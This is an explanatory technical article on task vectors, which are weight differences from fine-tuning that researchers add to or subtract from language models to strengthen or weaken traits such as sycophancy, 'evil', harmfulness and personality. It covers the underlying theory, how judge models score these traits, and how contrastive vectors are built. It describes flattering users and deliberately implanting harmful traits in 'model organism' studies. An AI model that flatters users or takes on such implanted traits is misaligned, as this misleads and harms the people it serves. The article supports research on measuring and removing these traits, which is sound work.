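# Weight Arithmetic and Task Vectors for Adding or Subtracting Behavioral Traits in Language Models

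## Task vectors, behavioral traits and how both are measured

Weight arithmetic changes a language model's behavior by adding numbers to its weights, or subtracting them, without training that model further. To get the numbers, a researcher trains a copy of the model to do something, such as flatter its users, and subtracts the original's weights from the copy's. Adding that difference to a model should produce more flattery, and subtracting it should produce less. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, mainly for skills such as recognizing traffic signs. Later researchers applied it to sycophancy, harmfulness and personality, where success is harder to define and much harder to measure.

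### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them. Most of the weights are in large matrices. The models in this line of research are usually small by current standards, with seven or eight billion weights. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the weights until the model's output resembles them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

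Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper variant called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard $B$ and $A$, and the resulting model runs as fast as the original. LoRA suits weight arithmetic because $BA$, multiplied by a scaling constant that Hu and colleagues use, is already the change in $W_0$.

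### The task vector and its coefficient

Ilharco and colleagues call the whole change, across all the weights, a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after it. To edit a model with weights $\theta$, one adds the vector times a number $\lambda$, the scaling coefficient:

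$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

The base model is the model that receives the edit, and it may already have been fine-tuned. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025), for example, uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

Suppose a model had only three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and fine-tuning moved them to 0.56, −0.28 and 0.10. The task vector is then (0.06, −0.08, 0.00), and different coefficients give these models:

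| Scaling coefficient | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.56 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

A coefficient of 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 gives a model halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights. The models at 2 and −1 are extrapolations that no training run produced. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they still work as language models, let alone that they show twice the behavior or its reverse. This has to be tested, so Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying values on held-out data.

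Extrapolating above 1 did work for personality. Sun and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that values below 1 gave a personality between those of the base and fine-tuned models, while values above 1 exaggerated the fine-tuned model's personality. With a low-agreeableness vector at 1, the model wrote that it cared only for people who could help it reach its goal, and at 2 it told the reader "you're just a pawn in my game."

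Coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly, because the effect also depends on the vector's length. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) settled on coefficients between 4 and 18 for vectors from training runs of at most 100 steps. A short run at a low learning rate changes the weights very little, so the vector needs a large coefficient.

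### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues described three operations, including addition and negation. Addition sums the vectors of several tasks to get one model that can do them all. With image classifiers, adding two vectors preserved on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and adding eight preserved 91.2%. It probably helps that vectors for different tasks tend to lie almost at right angles to one another. Negation applies a vector with a negative coefficient to weaken a behavior. For example, they subtracted a vector for toxic text from GPT-2 to make it produce less toxic text.

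Analogy handles a task for which labeled data are missing. If A is to B as C is to D, the vector for D should be roughly

$$\tau_D \approx \tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A)$$

Their example was classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labeled Yelp reviews. They took the vector from training on labeled Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on raw Yelp text and subtracted one from training on raw Amazon text. The subtraction should cancel what the two raw-text runs share and leave the difference between Yelp and Amazon. With a mid-sized T5 model, accuracy on Yelp was 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for a model fine-tuned only on labeled Amazon reviews and 93.4% for one fine-tuned on labeled Yelp reviews. The gain is small, but it appeared at all three model sizes they tried and also when they transferred from Yelp to Amazon.

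Task arithmetic adds weights position by position, so a vector fits only a model with the same architecture. That may not be enough, and Song and Zheng (2026) also stress a shared pretrained starting point in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The units inside a layer have no natural order. If they are shuffled and the neighboring matrices are adjusted to match, the network computes the same function. The same position may therefore do quite different jobs in two separately pretrained models, and a vector from one would then change the wrong units in the other. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model keep its original order.

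Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) made some progress on the architecture limit in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. They align the internal representations of two models of different widths, then transfer the vector from one to the other. Between two image classifiers, this raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 58.8% to 66.6%, while padding the vector with zeros to make it fit gave no improvement. Fine-tuning the wider model directly reached 90.4%, so the transferred vector achieved about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

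The edit costs nothing when the model runs. The new model has as many weights as the old one and performs the same calculations.

Activation steering, the main alternative to weight arithmetic, keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes text. At a chosen layer, software adds a fixed steering vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$ in the notation of *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. Researchers usually compute $v$ as the mean activation on texts that show a trait minus the mean on texts that show its opposite. The software has to repeat the addition every time the model runs.

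### Traits, and why anyone would want a bad one

A task comes with a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, while a trait is a tendency in how a model responds that can appear on any subject. Sycophancy is the standard example. In the test items used in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a user states a false belief, which the sycophantic answer endorses and the truthful answer corrects. Another trait is harmfulness, meaning readiness to help with requests that would hurt someone. Sun and colleagues trained one model for the high end and one for the low end of each of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

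A trait vector is a task vector meant to change a behavioral tendency. The arithmetic is identical, and the line between tasks and traits is not sharp. Perin and colleagues count hallucination, the habit of making up facts, as a trait alongside "evil" and sycophancy, but it could equally be called a failure at the task of answering correctly. Grading does differ, because sycophancy in open conversation has no answer key and comes in degrees.

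Researchers often want to give a model a bad trait so that they can study it. A model altered this way is called a model organism, like the mice that biologists breed with a disease. Ordinary chat models are poorly suited to such studies. On a scale from 0 to 100, Perin and colleagues measured 0.00 for evil and 3.60 for sycophancy in the unedited Llama 3.1, which leaves almost nothing to observe or remove.

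A trait's strength matters as well as its presence. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* reports a test of a safeguard against sycophancy in which activation steering was used to produce sycophancy in varying degrees. A safeguard that catches only blatant flattery would do very well against a model that flatters excessively, but might miss the milder flattery that users actually encounter. A model with the trait also supplies the vector that one would subtract to remove it.

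### Scores, tests and questionnaires

Researchers usually measure a trait with a trait score, which rates how strongly an answer shows the trait from 0 to 100. A second language model, called the judge, assigns this score using written grading instructions. It also gives a coherence score on the same scale for how sensible the answer is. Perin and colleagues asked each edited model 20 questions, sampled 10 answers to each question, and averaged the ratings from gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, over the 200 answers.

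Testing suppression first required making the model misbehave. System prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) elicited the trait on the same 20 questions, raising Llama's sycophancy score from 3.60 to 92.06. A low score after subtraction therefore means that the edited model resists an instruction to be sycophantic. It is weak evidence of how subtraction would affect a model that flatters unprompted.

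The coherence score guards against counting an edit as a success when it has made the model incoherent, since a large enough coefficient will make almost any model ramble or repeat itself. Perin and colleagues chose the strength of each edit by taking the highest trait score among the versions with a coherence of at least 70. That threshold is fairly low, since the unedited models scored around 90 or above on most of the questions. One of the chosen edits for evil had a coherence of 70.55.

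An edit may also have off-target effects, which are changes in behavior or ability outside its purpose. Researchers routinely check for them with two old benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. An edit can lower one score much more than the other. When Perin and colleagues added an ordinary task vector for evil to Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2% on MMLU and from 77.1% to 60.0% on GSM8K. A model can probably still pick the right one of four options after damage that ruins its multi-step calculations, so a paper that reports only MMLU may understate the harm.

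Ilharco and colleagues also tested a random vector with the same magnitude in each layer as the task vector, a control that deserves wider use. The random vector left GPT-2's share of toxic output unchanged at 4.8%, which rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have reduced it.

Sun and colleagues measured personality with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. Language models are unreliable when they rate themselves, so the researchers turned each item into an interview question and had GPT-4o score the free-form reply from 1 to 5. Unedited Llama 3.1 scored 2.80 for extraversion, the model they had trained to be extraverted scored 4.48, and the one they had trained to be introverted scored 1.95.

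They also counted trait-related words in 300-word self-descriptions. When they merged five personality vectors at once by plain addition, questionnaire scores correlated with the intended strengths at 0.58 on average, but word use at only 0.18. A model may therefore score as outgoing on a questionnaire without writing like an outgoing person. After subtraction, some models answered the interview with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, and a low extraversion score for such a reply is poor evidence of introversion.

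### What a judge model can get wrong

Nearly every trait result depends on a judge model, and judges have known faults. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports an audit of 21 judges that chose between two answers, covering some 541,000 judgments. On one benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini matched human verdicts 83% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other judges gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun but still favored an answer for its position in the pair. These figures do not carry over to trait scores, because a judge that rates one answer at a time cannot have a position bias, but such a judge can still be consistently wrong.

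Judges also tend to favor text they generated themselves, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Trait research has a related circularity. Perin and colleagues built their vectors from example answers that a judge had rated as clearly sycophantic or clearly not, then used a judge to score the edited models. If the judge mistakes ordinary politeness for sycophancy, the vector will add politeness and the sycophancy score will go up.

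Some researchers have checked the trait ratings that language models give. *PERSONA* (2026) reports high agreement among ratings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the ratings are unlikely to reflect a quirk of one company's model. The three models could still share a misconception, which only a comparison with human ratings can settle. Sun and colleagues had ten people score 400 interview replies and found a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o, the best validation among these studies. *MetaSteer* (2026) made a weaker check, with 50 steered outputs, one human rater and an agreement of about 0.70. Neither study tested gpt-4.1-mini on sycophancy or evil, so reporting that judge's trait scores to two decimal places overstates how well they have been validated against human ratings.

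Even with a perfect judge, average scores can be misleading. Perin and colleagues found that middling trait scores often occur because some prompts reliably elicit the trait and others hardly elicit it at all. After they subtracted a task vector for evil from the Qwen 2.5 model, its mean score under hostile prompts was 24.46, with a standard deviation across prompts of 34.21. The model probably behaves well on most prompts and as badly as before on a few, rather than being mildly evil on all of them.

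Small effects are also hard to measure with few prompts. In one steering test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), average sycophancy on 20 prompts dropped by 6.2 points with a standard error of 4.2, so the drop could easily be noise. Sycophancy fell on eight prompts and rose on three.

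## Why adding weight differences can change behavior predictably

Predicting the behavior of an edited model that no training run produced requires assuming that behavior changes in a simple way as the weights change. Calculus gives the conditions under which this assumption holds.

### The first-order expansion

Let $f(\theta)$ be a number that describes how a model with weights $\theta$ responds to one input, such as the log-odds that it endorses a user's false belief. If the change in the weights is small enough, then

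$$f(\theta + \lambda\tau) \approx f(\theta) + \lambda\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\tau$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ gives the rate at which $f$ changes with each weight. The predicted change in $f$ is the dot product of this gradient with the task vector $\tau$, multiplied by the coefficient $\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ should therefore double the change, and switching its sign should reverse the change. Adding two task vectors should change $f$ by the sum of their separate effects, $\lambda_1\nabla f\cdot\tau_1 + \lambda_2\nabla f\cdot\tau_2$.

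These predictions apply to $f$, but not to every score computed from it. Suppose adding a vector raises the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by 1, starting from even odds. The probability rises from 50% to 73%, but adding the vector again raises it only to 88%. A trait score that levels off at high coefficients is therefore compatible with the expansion.

The expansion ignores products of weight changes, and a function of two weights is enough to show how much that can matter. Take $f(w_1, w_2) = w_1 w_2$ at the point (1, 1), where $f$ is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1):

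| Edit | New weights | Predicted change in f | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 0) | (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Add (0, 1) | (1, 2) | +1 | +1 |
| Add both | (2, 2) | +2 | +3 |
| Subtract both | (0, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| Subtract both twice | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0 |
| Add a tenth of both | (1.1, 1.1) | +0.2 | +0.21 |
| Subtract a tenth of both | (0.9, 0.9) | −0.2 | −0.19 |

Each vector used alone has exactly the effect predicted by the expansion. Adding both has a larger effect than predicted, subtracting both has a smaller one, and subtracting both twice has no effect. The predictions are nearly right when the steps are a tenth as long. Neural networks contain many products like this one because they pass the output of one layer through the weights of the next.

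This is a reason to prefer short task vectors, and some evidence from real models fits it. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, which usually lengthens the vectors, hurt the sum of two task vectors sooner than it hurt the individual fine-tuned models.

### Why right angles are not enough

Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between task vectors from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. Most pairs were close to orthogonal, with a cosine similarity near zero. The largest exceptions were pairs of related tasks, such as two digit recognition tasks or two satellite image tasks. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that orthogonality lets vectors add with little interference, but they did not test this.

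Near-orthogonality is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0001 for a hundred million weights. A small cosine mostly indicates that two training runs did not change the weights in similar directions.

It doesn't tell us that the vectors leave each other's tasks alone. In the example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are exactly orthogonal, yet they interact through the product. They would get in each other's way even without the product, because the gradient has a component along both. If $f$ is an output that the first task depends on, the second vector changes it too. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state the right condition for the first-order approximation. Task $j$ does not interfere with task $i$ if

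$$\tau_j\cdot\nabla f(x) = 0 \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ of task } i$$

This compares a task vector with the gradients on another task's inputs, whereas orthogonality compares two task vectors with each other.

The same dependence on inputs appears inside a single layer. Suppose we merge two LoRA updates, and let the rows of $H_1$ be the activations that reach a layer on the first task. According to *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025), the second update adds $B_2A_2H_1^\top$ to that layer's output, so the weight change shifts activations in a way that depends on the input. This unwanted shift is zero if $A_2H_1^\top = 0$, regardless of the angle between the two updates.

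Experiments also suggest this. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports a method that keeps merged LoRA updates strictly orthogonal, for uses such as combining an object with a visual style, but orthogonality alone did not keep the two concepts separate. Conversely, Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, found that adding task vectors in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-weight language model, could work well even when the vectors were correlated.

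The best evidence for orthogonality comes from Liu and colleagues, who added a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update toward right angles with each other. This also made different tasks' vectors more orthogonal. With eight vectors added to the largest of three CLIP models, the penalty raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. Their proof that the penalty helps assumes that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's vector, which would make the two conditions almost the same. The penalty also limits the vectors' length, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the angles.

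Their stronger claim, that interference is almost entirely absent, seems overstated. They base it on the merged model's accuracy relative to separate specialists, which rose from 89.2% without the penalty to 100.1% with it. Dividing the merged accuracies by these figures suggests that the specialists averaged about 94% without the penalty and only about 88% with it, so some of the apparent improvement is due to weaker specialists.

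### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, introduced a name for what task arithmetic needs. Let each task $t$ have its own set of inputs $D_t$, with no overlap between the sets. A model is weight disentangled for these tasks if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x \in D_i\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets}\end{cases}$$

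Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\alpha_t$ is the scaling coefficient for task $t$. On traffic signs, the edited model should behave as if we had added only the traffic-sign vector. On inputs that belong to no task, it should behave like the pretrained model.

Disentanglement does not require linearity, because doubling a vector's coefficient may have any effect on the vector's own task as long as it has none on other tasks. Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement either, since a vector's effect can be proportional to its coefficient and also change behavior on inputs outside its task.

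Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from the ideal by counting how often adding a second vector changed a model's predictions on the first task, and vice versa. In CLIP, such changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became more common when both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the usual finding that the best coefficient for adding several tasks is below 1.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, but this is close to a restatement, because their definitions of disentanglement and successful task arithmetic are mathematically equivalent. Liu and colleagues object that disentanglement describes the desired outcome without explaining its cause. They propose that a good pretrained model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove that such separation would be sufficient under the first-order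 approximation, but concede that it rarely holds in practice.

Pretraining seems to matter. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained image models from random weights on the same eight tasks. For the smallest design, the single-task models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Addition also failed in versions of these models that were exactly linear in their weights. Linear models have no terms that multiply weight changes together, so the vectors must have been changing outputs on one another's inputs.

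The definition fits behavioral traits badly because it requires tasks to have separate inputs, such as traffic signs and satellite images, and sycophancy can appear in an answer to almost any question. If a sycophancy vector and a harmfulness vector both affect the answer to a request for medical advice, there are no separate sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ on which to separate their effects. Separate effects on different aspects of the same answer would be a different property, which results on image classification don't establish.

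### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

Before this work, a popular explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the first-order expansion is nearly exact. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its own expansion around the pretrained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_0+\tau) = f(x;\theta_0) + \tau\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

If the linear explanation were right, this linearized model should have performed about as well as the real one when given the ordinary task vectors. It did much worse, both on single tasks and with all eight vectors added, so ordinary task arithmetic in CLIP must also depend on nonlinear effects.

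They then fine-tuned the linearized model itself, which they call fine-tuning in the tangent space, by analogy with the tangent line that approximates a curve near a point. The resulting vectors are the best ones for a model in which proportionality and additivity hold exactly. For the smallest CLIP model the average accuracies were:

| Model and vectors | Eight tasks after addition | Target task after negation |
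|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no edit | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary model, ordinary vectors | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Linearized model, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Linearized model, tangent-space vectors | 76.5% | 10.9% |

For negation, a lower score on the target task is better because the aim is to make the model forget it. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as a control, fell from 63.4% to between 60% and 61% after all three kinds of negation. Tangent-space vectors therefore made the model forget more of the target task without a greater loss of accuracy on ImageNet. For addition, their advantage over ordinary vectors was smaller in the largest model, at 3.4 points instead of 5.1.

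Linearization alone cannot explain why task vectors don't interfere with each other. In a linearized model, a training step on an input $x'$ changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to $\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$, called the neural tangent kernel. Training on one task therefore barely changes the outputs on another if the kernel is close to zero between their inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found partial evidence of this in a CLIP model trained on satellite images. The kernel components that the model used were much stronger on satellite images than on pictures of cars.

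A practical drawback of the method is that one has to keep using the linearized model after the edit, which takes more compute than running an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues also cite doubled memory use and two to three times the training time. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) proposes a less demanding alternative, which changes only the parts of the network that move information between positions. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this alternative beat tangent-space training at addition on the smallest CLIP model, 78.1% to 74.7%, but was worse at negation. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) keeps the linearized training and adds a penalty for affecting other tasks, without needing those tasks' data.

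### Proofs about addition and negation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, without linearizing it. Each task is to choose between two labels based on whether a characteristic pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. The correlation $\alpha$ between the patterns of two tasks runs from −1 (contradictory) through 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (aligned).

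One analysis adds two task vectors to a model with weights $\theta_0$, giving $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$. The edited model provably does both tasks if $\alpha \geq 0$ and $\lambda \geq 1 - \alpha + \beta$, as long as $\lambda$ isn't too large. Here $\alpha$ measures how much the tasks have in common and $\beta$ is a small constant, so more similar tasks need less of the second vector. For contradictory tasks, the analysis finds no $\lambda$ that works for both.

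Forgetting the second task while keeping the first requires nearly the opposite conditions. A negative coefficient works for contradictory tasks, within limits that depend on $\alpha$, and any moderate negative coefficient works for irrelevant tasks. For aligned tasks, forgetting is possible only if the correlation is weak. These guarantees still hold when a rank-1 approximation replaces each task vector, which is mildly encouraging for LoRA, although the result depends on each task having only one pattern.

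Li and colleagues illustrated this with a larger image model that judged whether digits were odd or even. They colored the digits red or green so that color was a useful clue in both tasks (aligned), pointed to opposite answers (contradictory), or was informative only in the first task (irrelevant). They searched for the best $\lambda$ for each goal:

| Relation between tasks | Goal for the second task | Best λ | First-task accuracy | Second-task accuracy |
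|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Learn | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Irrelevant | Forget | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Learn | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Forget | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Learn | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | Forget | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

With aligned tasks, the best attempt at forgetting subtracted nothing. If traits behave similarly, subtracting sycophancy while keeping a closely related trait such as politeness would be hard. The 5.0% in the last row is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it isn't forgetting in the ordinary sense. The model was probably following the color rule from the first task, which gives the wrong answer on the second.

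The theorem about forgetting has a more serious limitation for trait removal. It assumes random starting weights, so the starting model cannot do the second task. For irrelevant tasks, $\lambda = 0$ already satisfies the theorem, even though nothing has been subtracted. The theorem therefore shows that a negative coefficient can leave the first task intact and the second unlearned, but not that subtraction removes a behavior the base model already has.

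Sun and Raskutti prove that the linear approximation holds for sufficiently wide pretrained transformers when training uses small steps and squared error. The approximation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. Their result on addition also assumes, in effect, that the kernel is zero between every input of one task and every input of the other. The result depends mostly on this assumption, which rules out interference in advance. They defend it by citing the near-orthogonality of task vectors, which is a weaker condition, though they say that their assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

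Their corollary on negation has a simpler problem. It defines the negated model as

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta_{\text{FT}} - \tau$$

where $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned model. Since $\tau = \theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta_{\text{PT}}$, the negated model is just $\theta_{\text{PT}}$, the pretrained model. The corollary then states that this model has a larger expected error on the task than the fine-tuned one. That is true, but it means only that fine-tuning helped. Negation as Ilharco and colleagues use it starts from the pretrained model and goes on to $\theta_{\text{PT}} - \tau$, and the corollary has no bearing on this step.

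The proof in the appendix uses a linear approximation of $\theta_{\text{PT}} - \tau$, a different model from the one in the corollary, but it compares that model only with the fine-tuned one. To show that subtraction weakens a skill the pretrained model has, the proof would have to compare the subtracted model with the pretrained one.

Let $\delta$ be the change in output that fine-tuning produces, and suppose that the fine-tuned model is correct apart from noise. The pretrained model then has an error of $\delta$. Under the linear expansion, the model at $\theta_{\text{PT}} - \tau$ has an error of $2\delta$, so its squared error, apart from noise, is four times that of the pretrained model. This assumes that the expansion remains accurate in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, where no training run has gone. The calculation also covers only the fine-tuning task, so it cannot rule out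 damage to the model's other abilities.

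## Building a trait vector from one fine-tuned model or from two opposed ones

Because fine-tuning makes the training text as a whole more likely, a model trained on extraverted dialogues learns their length, tone and subjects as well as extraversion. The resulting task vector includes all of these changes. Some researchers use the whole difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights as their trait vector. Others train a second model toward the opposite trait and subtract its weights from the first model's, hoping to cancel the changes the two runs have in common.

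### One fine-tuned model for each trait

Sun and colleagues built each of their personality vectors from one fine-tuned model. They used Big5-Chat, a set of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each Big Five dimension. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the ten sets, then subtracted the base model from each copy. Each run made three passes over its dialogues and took about 40 minutes on two A100 GPUs. They trained on the dialogues themselves (supervised fine-tuning) because earlier work had found this better at imparting personality than training on preferences between pairs of answers.

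The ten fine-tuned models scored as follows on the five-point questionnaire:

| Dimension | Model trained low | Base model | Model trained high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

The effects are uneven. Llama was already agreeable, so training it to be more agreeable raised its agreeableness score by only 0.45 points, while training it to be disagreeable lowered the score by 2.91. Training for low neuroticism lowered the neuroticism score by only 0.37. All ten runs used the same number of dialogues and the same settings, so the low-neuroticism vector is probably not much shorter than the others. If so, most of its length reflects something other than reduced neuroticism.

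The sweep applied each vector at 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 200 edited models. The correlation between the coefficient and the questionnaire score was above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, nearly the whole scale. A neuron-level method, which amplifies or suppresses the activations of neurons associated with a trait while the model runs, moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. Repeating the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced similar patterns.

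These results are good evidence that one can set the strength of a trait after training, but two of the figures look stronger than they are. A score that climbs quickly and then levels off can also produce a high correlation, so a correlation above 0.9 doesn't show that the score rises in a straight line. On agreeableness, the fine-tuned models had already reached 1.33 and 4.69 at a coefficient of 1, and raising it to 2 moved the scores only about 0.2 points further at each end. The range is also hard to compare with that of the neuron-level method. Sun and colleagues varied that method's strength from 0.1 to 2.0 as well, but there the number multiplies activations, so it isn't on the same scale as a coefficient on weights. A wider sweep might have given the neuron-level method a wider range.

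Adding a single vector did little visible damage. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed stable up to a coefficient of 2.0. A test of multi-step arithmetic might have shown more damage, given how differently the edits by Perin and colleagues affected MMLU and GSM8K scores.

### What else such a vector contains

The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, which is high for vectors with billions of components. The overlap is most surprising for a pair such as high and low extraversion, because two vectors that contained only the trait should point in roughly opposite directions and have a negative cosine.

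A little algebra gives the size of the overlap. Any two vectors $a$ and $b$ can be written as a shared part plus or minus a contrasting part:

$$a = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equally long, their shared and contrasting parts are at right angles, and the contrasting part makes up $(1-\cos)/2$ of each vector's squared length. This is 35% for a cosine of 0.3, so a high and a low vector of equal length share at least 65% of their squared length, and the trait must lie in the rest.

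Sun and colleagues attribute the overlap to conversational structure and emotional expression, which all ten datasets teach. The overlap matters more when subtracting a vector than when adding one, because subtraction also removes the conversational part, while addition only makes the model a bit more conversational. They suspect this is why some models fell back on disclaimers about having no feelings after subtraction.

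Sun and colleagues compared the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned models layer by layer, and concluded that the vectors adjust trait-related representations without disrupting general reasoning. On questionnaire items the activations diverged with depth, more sharply after layer 16, but on GSM8K problems they stayed about the same. This fits a vector that is mostly inactive on arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the vector contains only personality, because a habit of chatty, emotional conversation would also be inactive on an arithmetic problem.

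One could try to remove the common part by comparing many vectors. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) proposes a method that looks for directions in which every vector in a pool makes significant changes. It treats these as the shared component and the rest of each vector as unique to its task. The result depends on which vectors are in the pool. Conversational style would probably count as shared across all ten personality vectors. If the pool contained only the vectors for agreeableness, extraversion and low neuroticism, a warm tone might count as shared too, and removing it would weaken those traits.

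### The difference between two opposed models

A second model trained toward the opposite trait makes the comparison more direct. Start both runs from the same base model $\theta_0$, and let $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ be their task vectors:

$$\theta_+ = \theta_0 + \tau_+, \qquad \theta_- = \theta_0 + \tau_-$$

The contrastive weight vector is the difference between the two fine-tuned models:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = (\theta_0 + \tau_+) - (\theta_0 + \tau_-) = \tau_+ - \tau_-$$

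The base weights cancel, so one can compute $w$ without having the base model at hand. Suppose now that each run learns a shared part $s$, such as the format and subject matter of the data, and that the trait part $t$ enters with opposite signs. Then $\tau_+ = s + t$ and $\tau_- = s - t$, and the shared part cancels as well:

$$w = (s + t) - (s - t) = 2t$$

Suppose a model has three weights, the shared part is (2, 1, 0), and the trait part is (0, 1, 1). Adding the trait part to the shared part gives one task vector, (2, 2, 1), and subtracting it gives the other, (2, 0, −1). Their difference is (0, 2, 2), which is twice the trait part, so a contrastive vector needs about half the coefficient for the same change along the trait part.

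Cancellation fails if the two runs don't learn the shared part equally well. The table keeps the first run fixed and changes the second:

| Second run | Its task vector | Difference | Composition of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shared part, (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 2) | Twice the trait part |
| Smaller shared part, (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 2) | Twice the trait part, plus (1, 0, 0) |
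| First row's run, stopped halfway | (1, 0, −0.5) | (1, 2, 1.5) | 1.5 times the trait part, plus half the shared part |

The second row could occur if all the flattering answers in a dataset were letters but only some of the frank ones were. The vector would then include a preference for letters. The third row could occur even with perfectly matched data if one run ended early. In both cases the leftover scales with the coefficient, just as the trait does.

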